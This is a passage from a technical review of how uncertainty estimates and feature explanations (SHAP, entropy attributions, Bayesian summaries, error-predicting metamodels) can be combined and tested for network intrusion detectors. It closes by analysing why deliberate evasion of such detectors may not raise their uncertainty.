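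Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a general method. They draw N sets of weights, explain the prediction under each with any existing attribution method, and summarise the N results feature by feature. Besides the average, they use three summaries:

- "Intersection" is the 5th percentile of a feature's attributions. If it is positive, the feature supports the prediction in about 95% of the draws.
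- "Union" is the 95th percentile. It can be high even if only a small share of the draws rely on the feature.
- "UAI+" is the share of draws that give the feature a clearly positive attribution, meaning more than 5% of the largest attribution in any draw. The paper's formula computes the share below this threshold, but its maps and test results match the share above it.

| Feature | Average | Intersection | Union | UAI+ |
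|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login rate | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Packet size | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.88 | 60% |

Intersection ranks the login rate first, while Union ranks packet size first. The percentiles come from an earlier paper by the same group, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020). Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues adopted the approach for predictions of ocean dynamics in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022). They were more confident in an input's relevance if its attribution had the same sign in every sampled network.

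Bykov and colleagues justified averaging by proving that the average of the networks' explanations equals the explanation of their average output for simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. A developer can therefore explain one network at a time instead of holding all of them in memory. But the average can also fail to describe any of the networks. Suppose 50 of 100 networks give packet count an attribution of 0.8 and byte count 0, and the other 50 do the reverse. The average is 0.4 for each feature, although no network used both. Intersection is 0 for both, which suggests that neither feature clearly contributed to the alert, although every network relied on one of them.

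Bykov and colleagues find such patterns by grouping similar explanations of the same input. In the example, this would produce two groups of 50, one for each feature. When they explained a network's classification of a picture of trousers, they found seven groups. They use the groups to explore the variation, and don't assume that each one corresponds to a distinct solution the network could have learned.

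Saad and colleagues compared explanations of five copies of an ordinary detector trained on traffic and found that they mostly differed on the top feature. An analyst who sees only one copy's explanation cannot tell that the others would have given different ones.

Explaining N draws takes N times as long as a single explanation. Bykov and colleagues found 100 draws enough for a stable result. With Kernel SHAP at the settings Tian and Wang used, 100 explanations take about a million passes through the network. For a small network like the one in Talpini and colleagues' comparison, that means roughly 7 billion multiplications, which probably take a few seconds on an ordinary processor. This is fast enough for a thousand alerts a day, but not for every flow. With DeepLIFT, 100 explanations need only 100 backward passes.

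### How well the summaries work

Bykov and colleagues tested the summaries on images, where researchers can check whether an explanation points to the right object. They placed handwritten digits on unrelated photographs, so only the digit's pixels were relevant, and explained the classification of 10,000 such images. AUROC here is the chance that a random digit pixel gets a higher value than a random background pixel. Mass accuracy is the share of positive attribution that falls on the digit. The table shows the results for Monte Carlo dropout.

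| Explanation | AUROC | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One network with average weights | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that Union covers more of the object, while Intersection picks out a few pixels that almost certainly belong to it. Intersection's high mass accuracy supports their conclusion about it, but its AUROC of 0.17 is far worse than guessing, which means most digit pixels rank below the background. The average barely separates digit from background, so attributions probably vary more on the digit, in both directions. The same variation would raise Union's score. A high Union value can therefore mean the networks disagree strongly about a feature, so an analyst shouldn't read it as strong support for the alert.

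The results also depend on how the weights were drawn. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one set of trained weights, Intersection's mass accuracy falls to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.41. These are almost exactly the values expected if 78% of images scored 1 and 22% scored 0. The zeros may be images in which no pixel was positive in enough draws to remain in the explanation.

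The gains were smaller on microscope images of lung tissue. In locating the cancer cells that pathologists had marked, an explanation from one network with average weights had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for Union and 0.61 for Intersection, and the standard deviation across images was about 0.17 for every method. Bykov and colleagues suggest that pathologists could use Intersection to find the most reliable evidence and Union to avoid missing small tumours, but they did not test this with pathologists. A security analyst could use the summaries in the same way, starting with the features that nearly all networks rely on, but flow records have no marked regions to check the summaries against.

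A reason can be stable even when it comes from a flaw in the training data. Bykov and colleagues examined networks that recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures in the training data. The watermark had a positive attribution in at least 95% of the draws, which confirms that the network had learned the shortcut and that it was not an accident of one explanation. Similarly, the constant payload that Tian and Wang found in their flooding messages would probably be a stable reason in every network trained on that data. Agreement between networks shows that the training data consistently favour a feature, but that feature may be a recording quirk.

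### Explaining the uncertainty itself

The developer can attribute uncertainty to input features by replacing the detector's score in the Shapley calculation with a measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy. Suppose the entropy of a detector's output is 0.2 bits with neither login rate nor packet size, 0.3 bits with login rate alone, 0.8 bits with packet size alone and 1.0 bit with both. Adding login rate raises the entropy by 0.1 bits if it comes first and by 0.2 bits if it comes after packet size, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15 bits. Adding packet size raises the entropy by 0.6 bits if it comes first and by 0.7 bits if it comes after login rate, so its value is 0.65 bits. The two values add up to the full increase of 0.8 bits, most of which comes from packet size.

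Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. To show why an ordinary explanation is not enough, they use an outcome that equals X on average and has random noise proportional to Z. The best prediction is X, so ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to X, even though Z alone determines how far the prediction can be trusted.

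There are two ways to measure the detector's uncertainty when a feature is left out. Suppose background values replace the packet size, and the detector's probability of an attack is 0.99 for half of them and 0.01 for the other half. Each output has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the average entropy is 0.08 bits. This measures how uncertain the detector usually is when it sees a complete flow. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. This measures how uncertain someone would be without knowing the packet size.

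Watson and colleagues used the average entropy in their experiments. The attributions then add up to the difference between this flow's entropy and the background average. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* that a positive value means the feature makes the output more uncertain than it is for the average case. If the background consisted of borderline flows with an average entropy of 0.9 bits, the attributions for the flow above would add up to only 0.1 bits, even though the detector was very unsure about it.

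The total entropy is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and a developer can attribute each part separately. Because Shapley values are additive, the two attributions for a feature add up to its attribution for the total. For example, the 0.65 bits for packet size might consist of 0.10 aleatoric and 0.55 epistemic. This packet size would then make the networks' predictions differ, probably because the training data contained few flows like it. An analyst could check the recorded packets to see whether the value is correct. If it is, the SOC could label this flow and others with similar packet sizes and add them to the training data.

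If most of the 0.65 were aleatoric, more flows of the same kind wouldn't help, because attacks and benign traffic would overlap at this packet size. The analyst would need evidence that the flow record doesn't contain, such as the login server's log. The attribution doesn't show whether the alert is correct in either case. With a more typical packet size, uncertainty would fall by 0.7 bits rather than 0.65, from 1.0 with both features to 0.3 with the login rate alone.

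The uncertainty of a score does not determine how much its explanations vary. Five networks may all give a flow a probability of 0.5 for the same reasons, so the attributions agree even though the entropy is 1 bit. The 100 networks that split between packet count and byte count may all give a probability of 0.99, which has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A detector would need to report both the entropy and the variation in the attributions to reveal both cases.

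### Tests of uncertainty attribution

Watson and colleagues tested Shapley values in experiments where they knew which features should matter. In one, they created data with ten features, five of which determined the average outcome and the other five its variance. Shapley values for a model of the variance were close to zero for the features that affected only the average, and the reverse held for a model of the average. In another, they added a small amount of noise to one randomly chosen feature in the test data of four small public datasets, including ones on breast cancer, diabetes and sonar signals. The altered feature received large attributions, some positive and some negative, even though its values rarely left the range seen in training.

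This is encouraging for intrusion detection, where an operator might want to know which feature has changed on the network. But the tests with added noise used boosted decision trees and changed only one feature at a time. New software on a network can change the packet counts, sizes and timing of its flows at once.

Replacing values with background data causes more trouble when explaining uncertainty than in ordinary explanations, because it can create rows that no real traffic could produce. A good epistemic uncertainty estimate is high for such rows, so the explainer can create the uncertainty that it then attributes. Suppose a flow of 2 million bytes in 2,000 packets is familiar and has an uncertainty of 0.2 bits, the same as the background average. If the explainer keeps the byte count but uses a background packet count, the row is impossible and the uncertainty is 0.9 bits. If it keeps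 the packet count but uses a background byte count, the uncertainty is 0.3 bits. The Shapley values are then +0.3 for bytes and −0.3 for packets, although nothing about the flow is unusual. Watson and colleagues also warn against trusting attributions when the model has to extrapolate beyond realistic data.

*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses an evidential network to separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The usual uncertainty u depends only on the total amount of evidence, so it is equally low whether 40 units of evidence are split evenly between two classes or nearly all support one. The paper adds a measure of conflict, called dissonance, and traces both measures back to regions of an image. A similar method for flows could show an analyst which features support competing labels. However, Jeong and colleagues tested their method on images,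 and Shen and colleagues' doubts about u would also apply to an explanation of u.

Koenen and colleagues extend entropy attribution to models that predict several outcomes at once. Suppose a detector gives each of two connections from the same machine a 50% chance of being an attack. If the two are independent, their joint entropy is 2 bits. If they must be both malicious or both benign, it is 1 bit, and checking one connection shows whether the other is an attack. A feature that affects only this dependence gets an attribution of exactly zero when each connection is explained separately. Koenen and colleagues' method attributes the joint entropy and isolates the part that comes from the dependence between outcomes. They demonstrated it on forecasting models, and it would matter only for detectors that assess several connections together.

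### Bayesian autoencoders and drifting sensors

*Explaining Probabilistic Bayesian Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Intrusion Detection* (Yang, Qiao and Lee, 2024) proposes a "Bayesian explanatory model" for a Bayesian autoencoder used in intrusion detection. It accounts for the autoencoder's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and explains both individual decisions and the autoencoder as a whole. According to the abstract, fidelity and sensitivity analyses showed that the method identifies key features and gives robust explanations. The abstract gives no figures, so it can't support a comparison with SHAP or any other method.

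Such tests usually measure faithfulness and robustness, not whether the reported uncertainty is the right size. Researchers could check this by training new autoencoders on the same kind of data and explaining the same flows again. If the method gives a 90% range for each attribution, about 90% of the new attributions should fall within their ranges.

In research on industrial sensors, Yong and Brintrup's *Coalitional Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) explains an autoencoder's output with the average log-likelihood of the input and the epistemic uncertainty of that log-likelihood. The log-likelihood measures how well the autoencoder accounts for a reading, and the uncertainty measures how much the log-likelihood varies across sampled weights. A later version of the paper combines the results for all features from the same sensor, so that an engineer can see which sensor to inspect.

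They evaluated the explanations on sensor networks in which some sensors' readings had drifted. One measure uses Spearman coefficients, which show how consistently one quantity rises with another. Another is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of drifting sensors that the explanation identifies) and specificity (the share of stable sensors that it leaves out). An explanation that identified every sensor as drifting would score 0, because its sensitivity would be 1 but its specificity 0.

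In a related experiment, *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments* (2021) compared real deterioration with faulty measurements. The researchers trained an autoencoder on data from a machine with a healthy cooler, then tested it with the cooler at 20% and 3% efficiency. Separately, they added noise to sensor readings or shifted them by 5% to 25% of their mean. For each condition, they recorded the reconstruction error and both kinds of uncertainty.

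Similar experiments on network traffic would be easy to run. A researcher could alter one measurement by a known amount, recalculate the features that depend on it, and check whether the explanation identifies those features. The sensor studies support the method only indirectly, because a faulty sensor drifts independently of the detector, whereas an attacker may choose which features to change.

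### Why explanations of the same alert differ

Attributions for the same flow can vary because the networks differ, the explainer samples randomly, or the baseline changes. Each cause needs its own test and response.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Change the weights and keep the baseline fixed, with enough samples to make the explainer precise | Collect training data that show which features matter |
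| Sampling error in the explainer | Repeat the explanation with the same weights and baseline | Sample more combinations of features |
| Choice of baseline | Change the baseline and keep the weights fixed | Choose the baseline that fits the question, and state it |

Sampling error can be large because detectors have many features. Watson and colleagues calculate that the Shapley value of one feature out of 40 involves over 500 billion combinations of the others. An explainer can cover half of the total weight in the formula with about 0.1% of the combinations, but it needs more than half of them to cover 90% of the weight.

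The earlier two-feature detector shows how the error shrinks. Short duration added either 0.20 or 0.50 to the score, depending on the order. An explainer that picks the order at random and averages 25 such gains has a standard error of 0.15/√25, or 0.03. With 2,500 gains, it is 0.003. Attributions from different networks contain both this error and the real differences between the networks, and the variances add up:

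observed variance = variance between networks + variance between repeated runs

If attributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 across different networks and 0.03 across repeated runs on one network, differences between the networks account for √(0.05² − 0.03²), or 0.04. A developer who skipped the repeated runs would overstate the model's uncertainty. If all the variation comes from the explainer, the SOC spends time labelling flows to settle a disagreement between networks that doesn't exist. Fixing the random seed hides the problem, because the explainer then makes the same error every time.

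The opposite mistake is to treat model uncertainty as sampling error. Suppose a developer finds that attributions for packet size vary and responds by sampling more combinations on a single network. The result might be 0.900 with a standard error of 0.003, but that error applies only to the one network. Another network trained on the same data might give −0.1, as in the first example. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't sample at random, so they give identical results every time on one network, but this repeatability doesn't show what other networks would use either.

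Even the variation between networks is an estimate of model uncertainty, because it depends on how the developer draws the weights. Pituk and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* that common approximations, including variational inference and the Laplace approximation, don't update consistently when they receive new data. Bykov and colleagues accept that their results depend on the approximation. With Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, a developer could make the reasons for an alert look less stable by raising the dropout rate.

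The variation that comes from changing the baseline isn't an error. In the earlier linear example, the login rate's attribution fell from 0.56 to 0 when the background changed from benign traffic to password guessing, although the network's weights stayed the same. Someone who pooled these two values would get an average of 0.28 with a wide spread, and might conclude that the detector was unsure about the login rate. More training data wouldn't reduce that spread, and the average would hide how strongly the login rate points to an attack when compared with benign traffic.

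## Can explanations help predict when the detector is wrong?

Explanations can also improve the estimate of how likely the detector is to be wrong. The usual tool is a metamodel, a second model that predicts whether the detector's label is correct. Its inputs are the flow's features, the detector's class probabilities and the SHAP values for the detector's decision.

### How a metamodel works

Suppose a SOC has records of 1,000 password-guessing alerts that the detector scored at about 0.93, and 930 of them were real. The score is well calibrated, so rescaling can't improve it. But suppose SHAP values show that 800 of these alerts depended mainly on the login rate, and 784 of those (98%) were real. The other 200 depended mainly on packet size, and only 146 of those (73%) were real. A metamodel can learn this difference from the SHAP values, but not from the score alone.

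The simplest metamodel is a logistic regression:

q = σ(w₀ + w_x·x + w_p·p + w_φ·φ)

Here x is the flow's features, p the detector's probabilities, φ the SHAP values and q the estimated chance that the detector's label is wrong. The developer trains the detector on one set of labelled flows, runs it on a second set, and marks each of the detector's labels right or wrong. The metamodel learns to predict these marks, and a third set of flows tests it. The second set must be new to the detector, because a detector makes unusually few errors on its training data.

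A metamodel needs many examples of errors, and false alarms are much easier to collect than missed attacks. The detector in the earlier example raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and misses one attack. Analysts identify the false alarms as part of their normal review of alerts. Nobody reviews the flows labelled benign, so a metamodel trained on the analysts' verdicts would learn almost nothing about missed attacks.

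### How to test the combination

Once the detector and the background data are fixed, a flow's features determine both the detector's probabilities and the exact SHAP values, so the SHAP values add no information beyond those features. With enough examples, a flexible metamodel could predict the detector's errors equally well from the features alone. SHAP values can still help because there are few errors to learn from, and the metamodel can more easily learn a pattern such as a label's dependence on packet size when it receives that dependence as an input.

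A fair test therefore needs four versions of the metamodel:

| Version | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Flow features |
| Uncertainty alone | Flow features and probabilities |
| Explanation alone | Flow features and SHAP values |
| Both | Flow features, probabilities and SHAP values |

The gain from combining uncertainty estimates with explanations is the combined version's result minus the better result from the two versions that add only one of them. Suppose that, at the same rate of false flags, the plain softmax score catches 40% of the detector's errors, the versions with one addition catch 54% and 48%, and the combined version catches 55%. Combining them adds only one percentage point, although the combined version beats the softmax score by 15. A comparison like this, which adds or removes one part at a time, is called an ablation. Without one, the fact that a detector offers both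 uncertainty estimates and explanations is no evidence that either improves the other.

### How ODXU works

The most relevant experiment uses ODXU, a detector that *Uncertainty-Quantified Neurosymbolic AI for Open Set Recognition in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) introduced and *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* extended. It classifies single packets, not flows:

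1. A program turns the packet's contents into 1,500 byte values and discards the headers.
2. An autoencoder learns to compress these values into 12 numbers.
3. The developer replaces the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs the input with a clustering layer and trains the network further. This training pulls packets towards cluster centres, pushes the centres apart and penalises wrong class labels.
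4. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, assigns a class from the 12 numbers.

The loss in the third step has one term for each of these aims:

L = KL(P ‖ Q) + n(n − 1)/Σ‖u_i − u_j‖ + cross-entropy

Q assigns each packet to clusters according to its distance from their centres u, P is a sharpened version of Q, and n is the number of centres.

Only the second and third steps use neural networks. XGBoost makes the decision, so the probabilities and SHAP values describe a set of decision trees, and the results may not carry over to a detector that classifies with a neural network. Each path through the trees is an if-then rule, which is why the paper presents them as interpretable, but the rules refer to the 12 compressed numbers, and an analyst can't check "the seventh number is above 0.3" against a packet. The SHAP values also refer to these numbers, so they may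 be useful to a metamodel but not to a person.

On CIC-IDS2017, ODXU labelled 96.9% of packets correctly, compared with 93.4% for a fully connected network and 93.9% for a convolutional one. But it also labelled 9.8% of benign packets as attacks, compared with 2.6% for the fully connected network. On a link carrying a million benign packets a day, that would be 98,000 false alarms instead of 26,000.

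The researchers compared five ways to estimate ODXU's uncertainty. Two are simple scores, the gap between the two highest probabilities and the entropy. The other three are metamodels that all receive the 12 numbers. The first also receives the sorted probabilities and the gap, and the second also receives SHAP values for the predicted class. The third also receives the sorted probabilities and each feature's information gain, which measures how much the feature contributed to the trees overall.

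### What the comparison shows

The researchers tested whether each method could identify ODXU's errors on known classes and, in a second test, unknown attacks. For the second test, they withheld denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and slowloris attacks from ACI-IoT-2023, a US Army Cyber Institute dataset. Slowloris ties up a server by keeping many slow connections open. "Caught" in the table is the share of errors or unknown attacks that score above a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the other packets.

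| Test | Measure | Gap | Entropy | Metamodel with probabilities | Metamodel with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, CIC-IDS2017 | AUROC | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| | Caught | 40.1% | 40.0% | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| Errors, ACI-IoT-2023 | AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| | Caught | 52.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| Unknown attacks, CIC-IDS2017 | AUROC | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.745 |
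| | Caught | 21.2% | 21.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Unknown attacks, ACI-IoT-2023 | AUROC | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.938 |
| | Caught | 43.5% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 59.0% |

On CIC-IDS2017, both metamodels are clearly better at finding errors than the gap, which is a plain score. If 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the gap finds about 120 of them, the metamodel with probabilities 153, and the one with SHAP 161. Each method also flags 485 correct labels. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training a second model, and using SHAP finds perhaps eight more errors.

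Differences this small can appear even between metamodels with the same useful information, such as the one with probabilities and the one with information gain. Information gain describes the trees as a whole, so its values are the same for every packet and can't help tell packets apart. The gap adds no information either, because it can be calculated from the sorted probabilities. Still, the shares of errors these two metamodels catch differ by 0.7 percentage points on CIC-IDS2017 and 2.9 points on ACI-IoT-2023. In the same tests, the metamodel with SHAP catches 2.7 points more than the one with probabilities on CIC-IDS2017 and the same share on ACI-IoT-2023.

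The ACI-IoT-2023 error test may also be very small. The different methods caught 52.9%, 55.9% and 58.8% of the errors, which matches 18, 19 and 20 out of 34. If there were only 34 errors, each step in the ranking is a difference of one packet.

The results for unknown attacks conflict. With slowloris, the metamodel with SHAP caught 59.0%, ten percentage points more than the one with probabilities. This is the paper's best evidence that explanations help, although it comes from one attack. The best version of ODXU for ACI-IoT-2023 reuses an autoencoder trained on CIC-IDS2017, which contains slowloris traffic. If the researchers used that autoencoder here, the attack was not entirely new to the system.

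Both metamodels caught fewer of the withheld denial-of-service attacks than the plain scores did, which contradicts the paper's claim that metamodels consistently do better. The design of the test may be partly responsible. The detector had misclassified one in six of the known packets in the test, and flagging any of these errors counted as a mistake. At the cut-off from the error test, the SHAP metamodel would flag 53.6% of these errors, or 8.9% of all known packets. The cut-off therefore has to rise to bring the share of known packets flagged down to 5%, and more unknown attacks fall below it. Plain scores have the same problem, but less severely because they flag fewer errors.

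ODXU tests uncertainty and explanations separately, but no metamodel received both probabilities and SHAP values. It also lacks a baseline with only the 12 numbers, so we can't tell how much either addition contributes. The two also overlap, because the "explanation" version receives part of the detector's confidence. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its background average, so the metamodel can recover the output for the predicted class by adding them.

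An operator would also have to adjust the metamodel's output before reading it as a probability of error, because the researchers trained it on five correct labels for every wrong one. If 3% of the detector's labels are wrong in use, an output of 0.50 corresponds to about a 13% chance of error. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking of packets.

### One model for both outputs

Kolicic, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems*, avoided a second model by choosing a classifier that produces an explanation and an uncertainty estimate together. It adds up a separate function of each feature:

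f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)

The logistic function turns the total into a probability, and each term is that feature's contribution. Each f_j is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves. Its kernel k_j(a, b) sets how closely the curve's values at a and b are related, and the relation weakens as a and b move apart. For numeric outcomes y, training on inputs X gives each contribution a mean and a variance:

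mean_j = k_j(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

var_j = k_j(x, x) − k_j(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_j(X, x)

K is the sum of the kernels for all pairs of training examples, and σ² is the noise variance. Classification requires an approximation, but the idea is the same.

With one feature, one training example, a starting variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at the training example falls to 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.09. It is still 0.98 two length-scales away, where the length-scale is the distance over which the curve changes noticeably. So for a feature value that is rare in the training data, the explanation can be "+0.4, with a wide margin".

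The variances of the contributions don't necessarily add up to the variance of the total. If the login rate and packet count always rise together in the training data, the model can learn their joint effect precisely without learning how to divide it between them. Both contributions are then uncertain even though the prediction is not. An analyst needs the variance of the total to judge the alert and the variances of the contributions to judge the reasons for it.

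Kolicic and colleagues tested the method on about 11,000 web addresses, some of them used for phishing, with 30 features each. They compared it with three other models, which cover the other combinations of the two properties. The ordinary neural network has neither built-in explanations nor estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The neural additive model, which uses a small network for each feature, has built-in explanations.

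| Model | Built-in explanation | Epistemic uncertainty | AUC for phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | No | 0.978 |
| Neural additive model | Yes | No | 0.969 |
| Gaussian process | No | Yes | 0.955 |
| Additive Gaussian process | Yes | Yes | 0.952 |

This layout would suit an ablation, but the AUC here measures how well the models separate phishing from genuine addresses, not how well they predict their own errors. Having both properties lowers the AUC slightly. Kolicic and colleagues also used the models' uncertainty to choose which addresses to label, and found that labelling 10% to 20% of each new batch worked nearly as well as labelling all of it. They didn't compare this with labelling the same number at random, so choosing by uncertainty may not explain the result.

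Kolicic and colleagues also counted how often each feature's contribution had the highest variance. In the additive Gaussian process, it was usually a feature describing the links in a page's address. In the neural additive model, no feature stood out, which they attribute to the overconfidence of neural networks. They had no independent measure of which contribution was most uncertain, so the Gaussian process's more consistent result may not be correct.

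The model is also hard to scale to network traffic. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. Kolicic and colleagues reduced the computation by retraining on recent batches plus a random sample of older ones.

### Uncertainty as an input to the detector

*TAE-IDS* (Raj and Madiajagan, 2026) uses uncertainty earlier, to help decide the label itself. It starts with three non-neural classifiers: logistic regression, XGBoost and Extra Trees (a relative of the random forest). From each classifier's probability of attack p, it calculates the logit (log[p/(1 − p)]), the confidence (the larger of p and 1 − p) and the entropy. A recurrent network then combines these quantities into the final label, using an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each classifier.

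SHAP then explains the network's decisions in terms of these inputs. On UNSW-NB15, the Extra Trees logits for normal traffic and attack have average importances of 0.154 and 0.145, respectively. The confidence and entropy inputs together account for only 14% of the total importance. The analysis covers inputs from Extra Trees and logistic regression but none from XGBoost, although the paper describes all three models as feeding the network.

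The low ranking doesn't show that uncertainty is unhelpful, because with two classes the logit determines both the confidence and the entropy. If p is 0.9, for example, the logit is 2.20, the confidence is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. SHAP divides the credit among these overlapping inputs, and the network can infer a classifier's uncertainty from how close its logit is to zero.

Raj and Madiajagan's ablation adds all these inputs at once. Extra Trees alone labelled 97.97% of flows correctly, a simple combination of the inputs 99.30%, and the complete system 99.39%. The first gain is useful, but the ablation would need a version with only the logits to show whether confidence and entropy contributed to it. The second gain, 0.09 percentage points, is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs, 0.19 points, and moving from the simple combination to the complete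 system made inference about 200 times slower.

SHAP runs after the network has chosen a label, so it can't have changed these results. Raj and Madiajagan didn't test whether high entropy identifies the system's errors. A SHAP explanation can show that one classifier's uncertainty influenced the label, but it doesn't estimate the chance that the label is wrong.

SHAP was applied separately to Extra Trees, the most influential of the classifiers, to provide an explanation in terms of traffic. It ranks packet time-to-live values and window sizes among the most important features. Because this explains only one part of the system, it may mislead an analyst when the neural network overrules Extra Trees.

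### Detectors that offer both separately

Other recent detectors add uncertainty estimates, explanations or both to a finished design. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) presents an anomaly detector for industrial control systems, such as water treatment plants. The detector treats sensors, controllers and network devices as points in a graph and learns how strongly each one depends on the others. Conformal prediction controls the rate of false alarms, and the learned attention weights show which relationships most influenced the result.

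The abstract presents false-alarm control and the graph as separate functions. Controlling the false-alarm rate doesn't make the graph a correct account of the cause. Koistinen and colleagues cite the objection that attention weights learned from data may not match the real physical relationships in a plant, and so may mislead an operator.

*Transformer-aided guard*, a detector for systems that control physical equipment, adds Monte Carlo dropout after its classifier produces its scores and uses the variance of the repeated outputs as epistemic uncertainty. The method is easy to add because it leaves the main network unchanged. A developer could add SHAP just as easily, and neither would affect the other. Dropout applied after the classifier also can't show whether earlier layers have processed an unfamiliar input incorrectly.

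Explanations can help people study errors even without a metamodel. *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) uses SHAP to examine false alarms for user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights. This may reveal a feature that often misleads the detector. But the researchers select the false alarms using the true labels, which an analyst doesn't have when an alert arrives. To show that relying on this feature predicts errors, they would have to check how often the detector also relies on it in correct alerts.

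DeepWeave's Guarded version comes closer to a real combination because its rules help decide the label. Saad and colleagues compare it with the same network without rules, which shows how much the rules improve classification but not whether they help estimate the chance of an error.

### Explaining the expected error

A developer can also explain the metamodel itself. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) describes a metamodel that predicts when a forecasting model will make a large error, and uses Shapley values to explain the metamodel's predictions. In one dataset, series that were close to a straight line were less likely to produce large errors, which suggests that the forecasting model is less accurate on less regular ones.

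An intrusion detector's SHAP values might attribute an alert to a high login rate, while the metamodel's values might attribute the chance of error to an unusual packet size. The analyst would learn both why the detector raised the alert and why it may be wrong.

*Why is the prediction wrong?* (2023) also predicts the type of error. It summarises each case in a short profile, which a decision tree uses to classify the prediction as correct, wrong because the classifier is too weak, or wrong because the classes overlap at that point. Roughly speaking, a better model could fix the first type of error but not the second. On several general datasets, the diagnosis was right more than 80% of the time, and the tree also worked on classifiers and datasets other than those used to train it.

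That could be valuable in a SOC, where labelled errors from the local network are scarce. But a tree with only these three diagnoses cannot correctly diagnose a new attack that the detector confidently labels benign, because such an attack is neither an ordinary weak spot nor a case of overlapping classes in the training data.

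## Can uncertainty or changed explanations reveal deliberate evasion?

A metamodel learns from mostly accidental errors. In evasion, an attacker causes errors on purpose by altering malicious traffic so that the detector labels it benign. Evasion is a harder test than an unfamiliar attack because the attacker chooses the traffic and may know how the defence works.

### What the attacker knows and can change

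*MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the detector's design and weights, a gray-box attacker knows only the design, and a black-box attacker knows neither but can send traffic and observe the response. Most tests assume a white-box attacker. Few real attackers know that much, but these tests show how bad the damage could be.

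Altered traffic still has to work as an attack. Slightly changing every pixel of a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but a flow's features summarise packets that must reach their target and do harm. For example, password guessing has to deliver passwords, and a flood has to overwhelm its target. The features also depend on one another. If a flow's byte count rises and its packet count doesn't, its average packet size has to rise too.

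Wang and colleagues built some of these limits into their tests. They left features such as the protocol unchanged, kept values within valid ranges, capped the size of each change and adjusted related features together. Their first detector was a small neural network that separated denial of service from normal traffic in NSL-KDD, an old benchmark. It labelled 90.6% of unaltered flows correctly. When each change was at most 5% of a feature's range, three standard tests reduced its accuracy to 64.3%, 59.5% and 42.7%. Without the limits, accuracy fell to 2.4% or lower in all three.

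Studies that ignore these limits can therefore overstate the threat considerably. Even tests that apply the limits may overstate it, because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature row can satisfy all their rules without corresponding to a working attack.

### Why uncertainty need not rise

A detector combines evidence from many features, so small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in its output. Suppose a detector's raw score for "attack" exceeds its score for "benign" by 2.5, which gives a probability of attack of 0.92 and an entropy of 0.39 bits. If small changes in 50 features each reduce this gap by 0.1, the gap falls to −2.5. The probability of attack is then 0.08, and the entropy is 0.39 bits, the same as before the changes.

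Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at the decision boundary, where the gap is zero. It can therefore expose an altered flow that has only just crossed the boundary, but if the flow moves further past it, the detector is as confident as it was before the alteration.

Epistemic uncertainty would help detect evasion if altered inputs were unlike the training data. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) assumes this about images, treating altered ones as out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, expect a traffic flow that still works as an attack to stay close to other attacks. If so, its distance from the training data might not be unusual.

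Disagreement within an ensemble may not help either, because models trained on the same data can share a weakness. Wang and colleagues altered flows to fool their neural network, then tested other kinds of model on them. The average accuracy of a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, fell from 89% to 24%, while a decision tree's fell only from 84% to 77%. An ensemble that mixed neural networks with trees might therefore disagree more often about altered flows than one made only of neural networks, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

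Early results on images were more encouraging. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes* (2017) reported that the uncertainty of four kinds of Bayesian neural network increased under attack. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith (2018) examined why mutual information seemed to detect altered images well. Smith also identified cases where Monte Carlo dropout fails and proposed ensembles as an improvement.

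### Tests of uncertainty on altered traffic

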